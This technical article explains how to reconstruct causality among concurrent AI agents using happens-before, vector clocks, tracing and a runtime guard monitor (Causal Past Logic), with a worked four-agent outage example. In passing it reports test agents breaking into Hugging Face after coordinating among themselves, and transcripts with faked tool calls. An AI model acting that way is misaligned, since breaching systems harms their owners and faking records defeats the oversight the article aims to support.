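# Reconstructing which AI agent caused what: happens-before, vector clocks and distributed tracing in multi-agent systems

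## What has to be reconstructed, and from what records

When several AI agents work at the same time and something goes wrong, an investigator has to work out which agent did what, and which of those actions led to the bad result. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s in distributed systems, which are collections of separate processes that cooperate by sending one another messages. They developed the happens-before relation, which orders events using messages instead of clocks; vector clocks, which are sets of counters that capture this order while the system runs; and distributed tracing, which labels each request so that engineers can later find the work it set off. A group of AI agents is also a distributed system, so an investigator can use all three methods, but how much they help depends heavily on what records the agents leave.

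### Agents and what they can see

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM with tools and some freedom to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model processes the text so far and produces a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as open a file, run a command or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then processes again. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that share files and servers, treats tool calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything outside itself. This would help an investigator, because software could record everything an agent does to the world at a single point.

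Each agent has its own context, the text its model works from, which no other agent sees. What the agent reads stays there as it was when the agent read it. If an agent opened a file an hour ago, it will keep treating that text as the file's contents, however often other agents have rewritten the file since, unless it opens the file again or a message alerts it to the change. Lyu and colleagues call this accumulated picture the agent's view of the world, and much of what goes wrong between agents comes from outdated views.

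An agent's context is an incomplete record of what it knew, because the window is finite and long tasks overflow it. Anthropic describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation nearing the limit and starts again from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool results, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent may therefore act on one sentence of a summary after the source of that sentence has left its context. Delegation has a similar effect. A helper agent may spend tens of thousands of tokens exploring a question and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the context of the agent that asked contains the conclusion without the reading behind it.

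### Several agents at once

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature for running agents side by side. One session acts as the lead and starts others, called teammates, each a separate copy of Claude Code with its own context window. A teammate receives starting instructions from the lead and loads the project's general settings, but it does not get the lead's conversation. If the user tells the lead something important and the lead doesn't pass it on, the teammate won't have that information.

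The agents can claim work from a shared task list, and they can all work on the same project files. They also send one another messages, which Claude Code writes to a mailbox file for each recipient and then delivers automatically, so an agent receives these messages without calling a tool to fetch them. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most jobs and warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's work.

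One agent can affect another by instructing it, by messaging it, or by changing something that the other later reads. Software can record the sender and recipient of an instruction or message. A change to a shared file has no recipient to record, and the agent that makes it may have no information about who will open the file next.

### What the agents leave behind

An event is one recorded step of one agent, such as sending a message, receiving one, calling a tool, or reading or writing a file. A log is a list of events in the order in which a program recorded them. How much activity counts as one event is a choice. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) notes that, depending on the application, one event could be the execution of a whole subprogram or of a single machine instruction. For agents, an event can be anything from a whole working session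 to a single tool call. If a log has one entry for "updated and tested the settings", no later analysis can establish whether the test came before or after the update.

The richest record is usually the transcript, the running text of one agent's session. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's data directory, the program writes to disk whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. It deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and a user can stop it from saving them at all.

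Tool logs contain less detail. They list events that the agent software sends to a company's monitoring system, and they often leave out content to protect privacy. Current versions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, export only metadata unless an administrator chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. An investigator can learn from such a log that an agent called a tool and when, but not the arguments, such as the command it ran or the path of the file it opened. Claude Code can also export traces, which link each prompt to the work that followed from it, but tracing is off by default.

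Message logs also have gaps. Claude Code stores a team's mailbox files in the team's directory, which it deletes when the session ends. An investigator then has to look for the messages in the transcripts of the agents that sent and received them. Shared files are an even worse record, because a plain file holds only its latest contents. Version control, if someone has set it up, preserves earlier contents and the names of the writers, but it doesn't record who read the file, which matters just as much for tracing influence.

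None of this assumes that anyone wanted to hide anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after some 1,200 of them had found a way to talk to one another. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to work from transcripts that gave no times for individual actions. Most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked, and the message archive that the investigators received did not include all of the agents' communication.

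### An outage with four agents

Suppose a company runs four agents (Planner, Researcher, Tester and Deployer) that manage the settings of an online service. The settings are in one shared file.

Planner sends a task to Researcher and another to Tester. Researcher receives its task and writes a new but wrong setting to the file. Tester receives its task, tests the old version of the file, finds no problems, and sends Deployer the message "pass", which does not name the version tested. Deployer receives the message, reads the file, which by now contains the wrong setting, and deploys it, and the service goes down.

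| Event | Agent | What the agent did |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| p1 | Planner | Sent a task to Researcher |
| p2 | Planner | Sent a task to Tester |
| r1 | Researcher | Received its task |
| r2 | Researcher | Wrote a wrong setting to the shared file |
| t1 | Tester | Received its task |
| t2 | Tester | Tested the old version of the file |
| t3 | Tester | Sent Deployer a "pass" without naming the version |
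| d1 | Deployer | Received the "pass" |
| d2 | Deployer | Read the shared file |
| d3 | Deployer | Deployed the settings |

The rows go agent by agent. That r2 stands above t2 does not mean that it came first.

There is nothing exotic about an agent passing something it should not have passed. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises a study by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, who annotated some 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Incorrect verification made up 9.1% of them, and missing or incomplete verification another 8.2%. (Those frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures serve better as evidence that the problem is ordinary than as a current rate.)

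### Order, influence and responsibility

People who ask what happened in a case like this tend to ask three questions at once: what order the events occurred in, which events influenced others, and who is responsible.

Parts of the order are easy to reconstruct. Researcher received its task before it wrote to the file, and Planner sent Tester's task before Tester received it. But the ten events aren't enough to determine when Researcher wrote the wrong setting relative to what Tester was doing, and at least three orderings fit them.

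Researcher may have written the wrong setting after Tester reported the pass, in which case the report was true when Tester sent it. Or Researcher may have written it between the test and the report. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this pattern stale generation: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first then commits work based on the old value. Or the wrong setting may have been in the file before the test began, and Tester ran its test on an old copy still in its context. The ten rows of the table are the same in all three cases, but Tester appears more at fault in the third than in the first.

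The order of events doesn't establish influence, because an earlier event need not have affected a later one. The most important link in the example is between Researcher and Deployer, which never exchanged a message. Deployer read what Researcher had written in a file, so no message log contains the link. A transcript might, if it preserved the text Deployer got back from the file and someone compared it with what Researcher wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in research on agent failures generally, where logs record the surface of the interaction but not which information flowed where. The problem gets worse in longer runs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how one made-up fact or misdirected message can spread through successive rounds of work until its origin is hard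 to find.

Assigning responsibility requires a view of what each agent ought to have done, as well as facts about order and influence. Some researchers instead define responsibility in terms of order and influence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the culprit in failed runs, formally defines a run as a single numbered sequence of steps, with the system picking one agent to act at each step. The responsible agent is whichever one acted at the step where the failure arose. This definition is workable for agents that take turns, but if four agents act at once, their steps have no single order and somebody would have to choose one.

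### Why sorting by time is not enough

Sorting the combined logs by timestamp produces a single sequence that may be good enough for a rough picture. It can also put events in the wrong order because, as Lamport warned, real clocks are never perfectly accurate. Suppose Researcher's clock runs five seconds fast and Deployer read the file two seconds after Researcher wrote to it. The read would then appear three seconds before the write in the sorted list. An investigator who trusted the list would conclude that Deployer cannot have picked up the wrong setting from Researcher, and would look for another source.

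Events can be hard to order even within a single session. For Cowork, Anthropic advises sorting events by timestamp and using a sequence number to order those with the same timestamp. The sequence number restarts whenever a paused session resumes, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one.

Better clocks would fix some of this, but they would not show which events influenced which. When an agent acts, many events have already happened elsewhere, and most of them have no bearing on what it does. Beschastnikh, Wang and colleagues make this point about distributed systems in general in *Debugging Distributed Systems*, and add that a typical log does not contain enough information to recover which events could have affected which.

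Lyu and colleagues measured a run that shows how little accurate timing data can settle. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B was separately assigned to make a trial copy of one of the three, which would later take a small share of live traffic. Agent A listed the services. At 4.5 seconds, Agent B looked up its service's version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy from that version. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the copy.

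Both agents reported success. Agent A found the new copy in its final check but judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The bad version stayed in place, without triggering an alarm, until the day it was due to receive traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

The times in that run are about as good as anyone could want, but sorting the actions by time doesn't reveal the damage, because the last action is a correct repair. To see the damage, an investigator has to know what Agent B read at 4.5 seconds and that the copy came from that read. Even then, blame is not obvious. Lyu and colleagues attribute the fault to how the reads and writes interleaved and find no error in either agent's reasoning. Someone else might say that Agent A should have checked the copy after seeing it.

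In the four-agent example, more than one agent made a mistake that could have contributed to the outage. Researcher wrote the wrong setting. Tester was supposed to catch wrong settings, but it reported a pass without saying which version of the file it had tested. Deployer had the file open and did not ask which version the pass covered. Planner is easy to overlook because it only handed out two tasks, but as far as the ten events show, it told neither agent to wait for the other.

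## Happens-before and vector clocks

Lamport avoided the trouble with timestamps by defining order without using the time of day. One event happens before another if a chain of steps and messages leads from the first to the second, so that information could have travelled between them. If no chain connects them in either direction, then as far as the record goes neither event can have influenced the other, whatever their timestamps.

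### Lamport's relation

For Lamport, each process goes through its own events one after another, and here each agent is a process. An event a happens before an event b, written a → b, when one of three rules connects them:

1. The same agent performed both, and a came earlier in that agent's sequence.
2. Event a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. There is some event c such that a → c and c → b.

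No pair counts unless these rules force it to. Two different events are concurrent when neither happens before the other.

In the outage, rules 1 and 2 link Planner's task for Tester to the deployment step by step: p2 → t1 → t2 → t3 → d1 → d2 → d3. Rule 3 then gives p2 → d3, so what Planner wrote in Tester's task could have affected the deployment. Researcher received one message and sent none, so nothing it did happens before anything another agent did.

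The happens-before relation a → b means only that, in Lamport's words, "it is possible for event a to causally affect event b". Planner's message reached Tester, for example, but Deployer might have done the same thing if Planner had worded the task differently. Schwarz and Mattern (1994), in *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations*, prefer the name "causality relation" because one event can happen before another in real time without any chain between them. But that name could suggest that a chain from a to b shows that a caused b, which it doesn't. Course notes from Rutgers University use "potential causality", which is probably the safest of the three names.

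Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. Fidge's *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* compares events to beads on lines, one line per process. A bead can slide along its line as long as every message still points forwards in time. Researcher's beads can slide a long way. Planner's first message must come before r1, and r1 before r2, but neither r1 nor r2 has a fixed order relative to the other seven events. The ten events can be ordered in 36 ways consistent with happens-before, and in some of them Researcher writes the wrong setting after Deployer has already deployed.

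An investigator also cannot sort events into batches that happened "at about the same time". Planner's second message (p2) and the deployment (d3) are both concurrent with Researcher's write (r2), yet p2 happens before d3. Of the 45 pairs of events in the example, 14 are concurrent, and all 14 include r1 or r2.

Concurrency of this kind is common among LLM agents because other agents may change the shared environment several times while one reasons for seconds or minutes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for concurrency control in multi-agent systems, points out that a model's reasoning usually takes orders of magnitude longer than the action that follows.

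### A single counter

Lamport also showed how to number events so that if one event happened before another, it has the lower number. The software running each agent keeps a counter, which starts at zero and goes up by one with each event. Every message includes the sender's current value. When a message arrives, the receiver sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the value in the message. (Lamport's rule is slightly looser and only requires the new value to exceed the one in the message.) These counters are called Lamport clocks, or scalar clocks.

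Planner's two events get 1 and 2. The message to Researcher includes a 1, so r1 gets 2 and r2 gets 3. The message to Tester includes a 2, so Tester's events get 3, 4 and 5, and Deployer's get 6, 7 and 8.

Whenever a → b, the number of a is smaller than the number of b, because every link in the chain increases the count. Lamport calls this the Clock Condition. The converse is false, so an investigator can't infer from a smaller number that a chain exists. For example, Researcher's write is numbered 3 and the deployment is numbered 8, but no message path joins them.

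No other way of assigning single numbers would fix this. If a smaller number always meant a chain, any two concurrent events would need equal numbers. Both r1 and r2 are concurrent with Tester's test, so both would share its number. But r1 happens before r2, so their numbers must differ.

The defect matters if someone sorts the combined log by these counters. Researcher's write, at 3, comes just before Tester's test, at 4, so a reader would conclude that the wrong setting was already in the file when Tester ran its test. That is the worst interpretation for Tester, but the one-point gap depends only on how many steps each agent happened to log. If Researcher had opened three files before writing, its write would have been numbered 6. The sorted log would then show Tester reporting honestly on a file that Researcher changed afterwards, even though Tester had done nothing differently.

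None of this mattered for Lamport's purpose, which was to let processes competing for a shared resource agree on who goes first. Any order works as long as they all compute the same one. An investigator can reliably use the counters only to rule out influence in one direction. For example, the deployment, at 8, cannot have influenced the write, at 3. But clearing an agent requires showing that its action did not influence the harm, and Schwarz and Mattern stress that neither scalar clocks nor real time can in general prove two events independent.

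### A counter for every agent

Vector clocks make up for this by keeping more counters. The software running each agent maintains a whole list, with one entry for every agent in the system. Schwarz and Mattern report that people kept reinventing such lists, first for distributed databases in the early 1980s, and often without knowing of each other's work. Fidge and Mattern then developed them as a generalisation of Lamport's clocks and worked out their mathematics. The rules, in Schwarz and Mattern's version, are:

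1. Every list starts with zeros only.
2. With each event, an agent's own entry in its own list goes up by one.
3. Every message includes a copy of the sender's list, with the sending already counted.
4. When a message arrives, the receiver's own entry goes up by one, and then each entry becomes the larger of the receiver's value and the value in the message.

The table gives the values for the outage, with the entries in the order Planner, Researcher, Tester, Deployer. (The last column belongs to a variant explained further down.)

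| Event | What happened | Scalar clock | Vector clock | Vector clock if the file carries one |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| p1 | Planner sent Researcher a task | 1 | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| p2 | Planner sent Tester a task | 2 | (2,0,0,0) | (2,0,0,0) |
| r1 | Researcher received its task | 2 | (1,1,0,0) | (1,1,0,0) |
| r2 | Researcher wrote the wrong setting | 3 | (1,2,0,0) | (1,2,0,0) |
| t1 | Tester received its task | 3 | (2,0,1,0) | (2,0,1,0) |
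| t2 | Tester tested the old version | 4 | (2,0,2,0) | (2,0,2,0) |
| t3 | Tester sent the "pass" | 5 | (2,0,3,0) | (2,0,3,0) |
| d1 | Deployer received the "pass" | 6 | (2,0,3,1) | (2,0,3,1) |
| d2 | Deployer read the file | 7 | (2,0,3,2) | (2,2,3,2) |
| d3 | Deployer deployed the settings | 8 | (2,0,3,3) | (2,2,3,3) |

Each event e has a list, V(e). V(e) is smaller than V(f), written V(e) < V(f), if no entry in V(e) exceeds the corresponding entry in V(f) and the two lists differ. The central result is that e happens before f exactly when V(e) < V(f).

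The proof uses the history of an event, meaning the event itself together with everything that happens before it. The rules keep each agent's entry in V(e) equal to the number of that agent's events in e's history. An ordinary step adds only itself to the history, while a receipt adds itself and merges the histories of sender and receiver. For any one agent, each of those two histories contains that agent's events from the first up to some point, with none skipped, so merging them gives the longer run of events, which is why rule 4 takes the larger value.

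Now suppose that e → f. Every event in e's history is also in f's history, so no entry of V(e) exceeds the corresponding entry of V(f). The event f is in its own history but not in e's, because otherwise f → e would also hold and e would happen before itself. So at least one entry of V(f) is strictly larger, and V(e) < V(f).

Suppose instead that V(e) < V(f), so no count in V(e) exceeds the matching count in V(f). Histories don't skip any of an agent's earlier events, so f's history contains all of e's history, including e itself. Since V(e) and V(f) differ, e and f are different events. The history of f contains only f and the events that happened before it, so e → f.

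To check whether event e happens before event f of a different agent, it is enough to compare one entry from each list. Event e happens before f exactly when e's entry for its own agent is no larger than f's entry for that agent. Tester sends the "pass" as its third event, so the sending has a 3 in Tester's place. Deployer's receipt of it also has a 3 there, so the sending happens before the receipt.

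Anyone who applies the shortcut to real logs should check which version of the rules the software follows. In Fidge's version, the receiver sets the sender's entry to one more than the value in the message, to allow for transit time, and the test checks for strictly smaller entries. Either version works as long as the update rule and the test both come from it. Fidge's test, applied to the values in the table, would miss the link between sending the "pass" and receiving it, because 3 is not smaller than 3.

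### The wrong agent cleared

Researcher's write has the list (1,2,0,0) and the deployment has (2,0,3,3). The write has the smaller entry for Planner and the larger entry for Researcher, so neither list is smaller than the other and the events are concurrent. An investigator who had only the message clocks would conclude that Researcher's write cannot have affected the deployment. They would still suspect Planner and Tester but rule out Researcher, which wrote the bad setting.

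The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to the company's agents because they share a file. Schwarz and Mattern assume that processes communicate only by messages and share no memory.

One repair is to store the writer's list with the file and treat reading the file as receiving a message from the agent that wrote it. Assume that nobody had changed the old version during this run, so its list is all zeros and Tester's values stay as they were. Researcher's write stores (1,2,0,0) with the file. When Deployer reads the file, it raises its own entry by one, giving (2,0,3,2), then merges in the file's list to get (2,2,3,2). The deployment then has the list (2,2,3,3). No entry of (1,2,0,0) exceeds the matching entry of (2,2,3,3), so the lists now show the missing link, that the write happens before the deployment. This repair reduces the number of possible sequences from 36 to 21.

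*Token Coherence* (2026), a design for keeping shared documents up to date across LLM agents, similarly orders writes with one counter per agent. It uses simple version numbers for a single document and supports full vector clocks when changes to one document depend on another.

A clock on the file would also have been useful before the outage. When Deployer read the file, the "pass" it had received carried the list (2,0,3,0) and the file carried (1,2,0,0). The file's list includes two of Researcher's events that are missing from the list on the "pass". So Tester cannot have tested the version that Deployer had open, assuming the software attached a clock to every write and merged it on every read. Ordinary code could have compared the lists and stopped the deployment without asking a model. If the list on the "pass" had included both events, that would have shown only that the new version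 could have reached Tester before Tester reported, not that Tester had tested it.

Even with this repair, Researcher's write remains concurrent with Tester's test, so the clocks don't show whether the wrong setting was already in the file when the test began.

### What an agent could have known

The causal past of an event is the set of all events that happen before it. Schwarz and Mattern's "causal history" also includes the event itself. A vector clock records the causal past compactly. With the clock on the file, the deployment's (2,2,3,3) means its causal past contains two events by Planner, two by Researcher, three by Tester and two by Deployer, whose count of three includes the deployment itself.

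Schwarz and Mattern also read each vector clock entry as a measure of knowledge, the number of another agent's events that this agent could have heard about. That knowledge may be badly out of date because, as Fidge puts it, what one process knows of another is limited by the speed at which information can travel. The causal past therefore sets an upper limit on what an agent knew when it acted, as long as the record includes every channel.

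The agent may have known much less than its causal past contains. It can lose a message when it compacts its context, or the message can leave out the part that matters. Tester's test is in the causal past of the deployment, but Deployer received only the word "pass" about it.

Lamport compares happens-before with special relativity, in which one event comes before another if a signal *could* have travelled between them, but he deliberately counts only the messages that processes actually sent. This narrows what "could have known" means. If the wrong setting was in the file before the test began, but Tester used an old copy in its context, Researcher's write is not in the causal past of the test. A single read of the file would have put it there. We can therefore use the causal past to answer a charge that an agent ignored information it had received, but not a charge that it should have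 looked.

An investigator can compute vector clocks after the agents have run if the logs show which send each receipt matches. In Schwarz and Mattern's simple procedure, the investigator starts at the event of interest and steps back to the same agent's previous event and, if the event is a receipt, to the matching send as well. The investigator repeats this for each event reached, marking events to avoid counting them twice and keeping a tally for each agent. Each event has at most two immediate predecessors, so the work grows in proportion to the number of events in the history.

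Fidge's lists can grow as agents join a run. An agent's list gains an entry for each new process it hears from, directly or indirectly, and a missing entry counts as zero. An agent that crashes and restarts is harder to handle, because it may have lost what it had learned. The notes from Rutgers University advise treating it as a new process in most systems. That also seems sensible for an agent that resumes from a summary, at least if the summary has little detail, though it makes the lists longer.

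### ZipperGen

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses the causal past while the agents are still working to decide whether one of them may go ahead, rather than to investigate damage afterwards.

The logic extends ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for coordinating LLM agents. A programmer writes one global workflow that specifies who sends what to whom and who performs each action and makes each decision. ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes the method. (A message sequence chart is a standard diagram with one vertical line per participant and an arrow for each message, much like Lamport's diagrams.) The method treats every model call, tool call and human decision as a black box, so its guarantees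 cover who waits for whom but not whether any answer is right.

Each branch or loop in a workflow has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go. ZipperGen adds control messages that carry the decision to the other agents affected. In one of the paper's examples, a planner may send its plan to a human reviewer, and it then sends the plan to an executor without waiting for the review. The reviewer and executor both report to an orchestrator. The executor may well finish first, and an orchestrator that took messages as they arrived would then accept the result before the critique, leaving the workflow unable to finish properly. The planner's control message signals to the orchestrator that it should wait for the critique.

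Some control messages are unavoidable. Suppose agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat a loop, and agent B must take one step per round. Only A sees the coin, so B can't tell how many steps to take unless A signals each time.

Bollig and colleagues proved that the programs ZipperGen derives cannot deadlock, meaning the agents never all end up waiting for one another, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The result also holds for workflows that an LLM writes at run time. The derived programs help with accountability too. If the global workflow puts a human approval before a risky tool call, the programs preserve that order, so the approval is in the causal past of the call.

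### A decision made before bad news arrives

An agent can still base a decision on old information. Bollig's main example is a code review with four participants. An Orchestrator hands out a patch, a TestRunner tests it, a Security agent scans it for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The TestRunner and the Security agent work at the same time and may send corrections after their first reports.

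The TestRunner's required checks pass, and its report reaches the Committer. A later check fails, and the TestRunner sends an update. Before the update arrives, the Committer receives the Orchestrator's proposal to merge and has to decide whether to accept it.

A monitor that read a single log, sorted by when the agents sent their messages, would find the failure before the decision and block the merge, which would be better for the software. But the Committer doesn't have that log, and the failure is not in its causal past when it decides. Under Bollig's rules it may merge, and may keep merging until it receives news of a failure. A company that can't accept this would have to change the workflow, for example by making the TestRunner confirm that it has finished before the Orchestrator sends the proposal. A later review can fairly distinguish a Committer that merged after receiving the failure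 report from one that merged while the report was in transit.

Causal Past Logic is a small language for writing conditions of this kind. Its distinctive operator, @B(...), evaluates the condition in brackets at agent B's latest visible event, which is the last of B's events in the causal past of the decision. If B is the agent making the decision, that event is the decision itself. A vector clock already identifies the latest visible event. For example, if the Committer's clock has a 4 in the TestRunner's place, the latest visible TestRunner event is its fourth. A related form, @B.x, fetches the value of a variable x at B's latest visible event.

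Two further operators deal with time on a single agent's line. Y refers to the agent's previous event, and S means "since". The Committer's condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The condition holds if the TestRunner's visible events include a pass after which its status has never been "failed" or "pending". The TestRunner's status becomes "pending" whenever it starts on another version of the patch, so a pass on an earlier version does not count. The full guard includes a matching condition for the Security agent. It also checks that @TestRunner.candidate and @Security.candidate both equal the candidate in the merge proposal, so that both reports concern the version about to be merged.

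That last check was missing in the outage. A guard requiring @Tester.version = version would have kept Deployer from relying on a pass for the old file, if Tester had recorded which version it tested.

Using "not" in such guards requires care. Under Bollig's definitions, any @ condition about an agent is false if none of that agent's events are visible. So if the TestRunner has never reported, a guard that requires a visible pass will block the merge, but one that requires only "not @TestRunner(status = failed)" will allow it, because the condition after "not" is false.

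### How the monitor works

Each agent has its own monitor, which stores a vector clock and two tables. The first table records whether each part of each guard was true at every other agent's latest visible event. The second stores the values of the variables that guards look up remotely. The monitor also holds the agent's current variables and, during an update, the results from the agent's previous event.

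When a message arrives, the monitor compares the message's clock with its own, agent by agent. Where the message's entry is larger, the sender had more recent information about that agent, so the monitor copies the corresponding rows from the message. It then merges the clocks, counts the new event, updates the local variables and evaluates every part of every guard. If the event is a send, the monitor attaches its clock and both tables to the outgoing message.

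Suppose the TestRunner sends its pass as its fourth event and its failure update as its sixth. Once the pass arrives, the Committer's entry for the TestRunner is 4 and its table lists the test condition as true. The merge proposal comes from the Orchestrator, which has no newer information about the TestRunner, so the TestRunner's rows stay the same and the guard allows the merge. When the failure update arrives, the monitor replaces those rows because 6 is larger than 4, and the condition becomes false. If the two reports had arrived in the opposite order, the late pass would not have changed the TestRunner's rows, because 4 is smaller than 6.

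To evaluate "A since B" at an agent's event, the monitor only needs to remember whether it was true at that agent's previous event, not the agent's full history. "A since B" is true at an event if B is true there, or if A is true there and "A since B" was true at the previous event.

The scheme builds on PT-DTL, a logic Sen and colleagues published in 2004. PT-DTL assumes that every process knows the others' starting values. In Bollig's version, an agent has no values for another agent until it hears from that agent. This seems more realistic for agents that begin with separate contexts.

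### What is proved, and what it costs

Bollig proved that after each event the monitor's answer for every guard equals the true answer, as defined on the full diagram of events and messages. The central steps, which resemble the proof for vector clocks, show that each clock entry equals the number of visible events and that each table row describes the latest of them. Lean has checked the definitions, the update procedure and this theorem. The Lean proof does not cover the Python code, the finite tables that the program uses or the bounds on their size. The theorem also assumes that each receiver gets exactly the data that the sender's monitor produced, so it does not protect against an agent that forges this data. A guard can also be correct about what the TestRunner recorded even if the tests were useless.

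The costs are small at the scale of the code review. With four agents and a guard of 16 parts, the monitor took between 0.05 and 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Bollig then varied the number of agents, the number of elementary conditions in the guard and the number of variables that it looked up:

| Agents | Conditions | Variables | Time per receipt (ms) | Data per message (KB) |
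| --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.448 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 | 58.0 |

The slowest case took about three milliseconds, which is very little compared with the seconds or minutes a model spends reasoning. Message size is the larger burden, because every message includes rows about every agent. The measurements leave out the time needed to encode and transmit this data, so the real delay would be somewhat longer.

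Bollig also tested whether an AI agent could write the guards. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, got two short plain-English descriptions and attempted each three times. The easier task was to have the last agent in a chain of four report a coin toss that the first agent had recorded, and all three attempts worked. The harder task needed a "since" condition evaluated on another agent's history, which ZipperGen's guide for coding agents didn't explain. All three attempts ended with a correct guard that gave the right answer on all 27 possible sequences of three status updates. In one attempt, Codex first placed the "since" outside the @ operator, which made the guard examine the wrong agent's history, but it found the mistake with its own tests and fixed it.

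There were only six attempts, and neither task required the agent to check that a result was for the current version, the check that would have prevented the outage.

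## What logical and physical clocks cannot show

Vector clocks grow with the number of agents, as does the data that Bollig's monitor attaches to messages. With 1,000 agents and eight-byte counters, each message carries 8,000 bytes of clock, even if its content is a single word. If each agent logs 1,000 events and stores the whole vector with each one, the clocks alone take eight gigabytes.

Earlier research on these clocks assumes that every agent records its messages honestly, according to *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2025). If they do, size is the most obvious difficulty, though probably not the worst for an investigator.

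### How small an exact clock can be

Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, proved that vector clocks with fewer entries than there are processes (here, agents) do not work in general. The proof uses a message pattern in which the agents form a circle. Each agent sends a message to every other agent except its left-hand neighbour, and reads incoming messages only after it has finished sending.

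For each agent i, let aᵢ be its first event and bᵢ the last event of its left-hand neighbour. By bᵢ, the neighbour has heard from every agent except i. So aᵢ and bᵢ are concurrent, but aⱼ happens before bᵢ for every other agent j.

Now suppose the vectors have fewer entries than there are agents. Since aᵢ does not happen before bᵢ, aᵢ's vector must be larger than bᵢ's in at least one entry. There are more agents than entries, so two agents, i and j, must share such an entry. In that entry, aᵢ > bᵢ and aⱼ > bⱼ. But aⱼ → bᵢ requires bᵢ ≥ aⱼ, and aᵢ → bⱼ requires bⱼ ≥ aᵢ. So aᵢ > bᵢ ≥ aⱼ > bⱼ ≥ aᵢ, which is impossible.

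The proof covers vectors that software compares entry by entry. *Causality Is Expensive (and What To Do About It)* (2014) notes that nobody had proved the same for every possible encoding, though nobody had found a smaller one.

In *An Offline Algorithm for Dimension-Bound Analysis*, Ward doubted that real programs ever behave like the circle. Ward analysed several dozen runs with 3 to 300 processes and found that ten numbers per event would have been enough for every run. The number needed depends on the dimension of the order, which is the smallest number of sorted lists such that one event happens before another exactly when it comes earlier in all of them.

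The outage, with message links only, needs just two lists:

- p1, r1, r2, p2, t1, t2, t3, d1, d2, d3
- p1, p2, t1, t2, t3, d1, d2, d3, r1, r2

Each event's timestamp is its position in the two lists. Researcher's write gets (3,10) and the deployment gets (10,8), so the two are concurrent, as before. Each timestamp now uses half as many numbers.

Making such lists requires a record of the whole run, which an investigator has but a guard that must decide during the run does not. *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* (Vaidya and Kulkarni, 2016) showed how much difference this makes when an orchestrator has many workers that communicate only with it.

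Suppose 1,000 workers each send the orchestrator one message, and the software must stamp every event as it happens. If the stamps have fewer than 1,000 entries, picking one worker per entry whose send event has the largest value there leaves at least one worker unpicked. That worker's message may arrive last. Just before it does, the orchestrator has received messages from all the picked workers, so its own stamp is at least as large in every entry as the stamp on the unpicked worker's send event. Comparing the two stamps would then place that send event in the orchestrator's past, although the message is still on its way.

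Four numbers are enough to stamp a worker's event if the software may complete the stamp later. They identify the worker, the event's place in that worker's sequence, the latest orchestrator event that could have affected it, and the first orchestrator event that the worker's next message reached. An event at one worker happens before an event at another exactly when the fourth number in the first event's stamp is no larger than the third number in the second event's stamp. Each stamp takes 32 bytes instead of about 8,000, but a guard can't use it until it is complete.

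Vector clocks can also be smaller when agents share files. *An Optimal Vector Clock Algorithm for Multithreaded Systems* (2019) lets the entries stand for threads, shared objects or a mix of both, so 1,000 agents that did nothing except act on five shared files would need only five entries.

### Agents that come and go

Vector clocks keep entries for agents that have finished. If a lead agent starts 20 short-lived helpers an hour, the clock will hold 480 helper entries after a day, even if only three helpers are still running.

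Deleting old entries from a vector clock is risky. Almeida, Baquero and Fonte explain in *Interval Tree Clocks* that software can safely remove a finished process only once every active process has learned that it ended, and a single unreachable process delays the removal indefinitely. Amazon's database Dynamo deleted old, inactive entries anyway, which created some risk that outdated changes would reappear.

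An interval tree clock replaces fixed entries with shares of the interval from 0 to 1. The first agent owns all of it. When it starts a helper, it gives the helper half of its share and a copy of its clock. An agent records an event by raising the counter over part of its share, and no other agent can raise the counter over that part at the same time. When the helper finishes, it passes its share and what its clock recorded to an agent that is still running.

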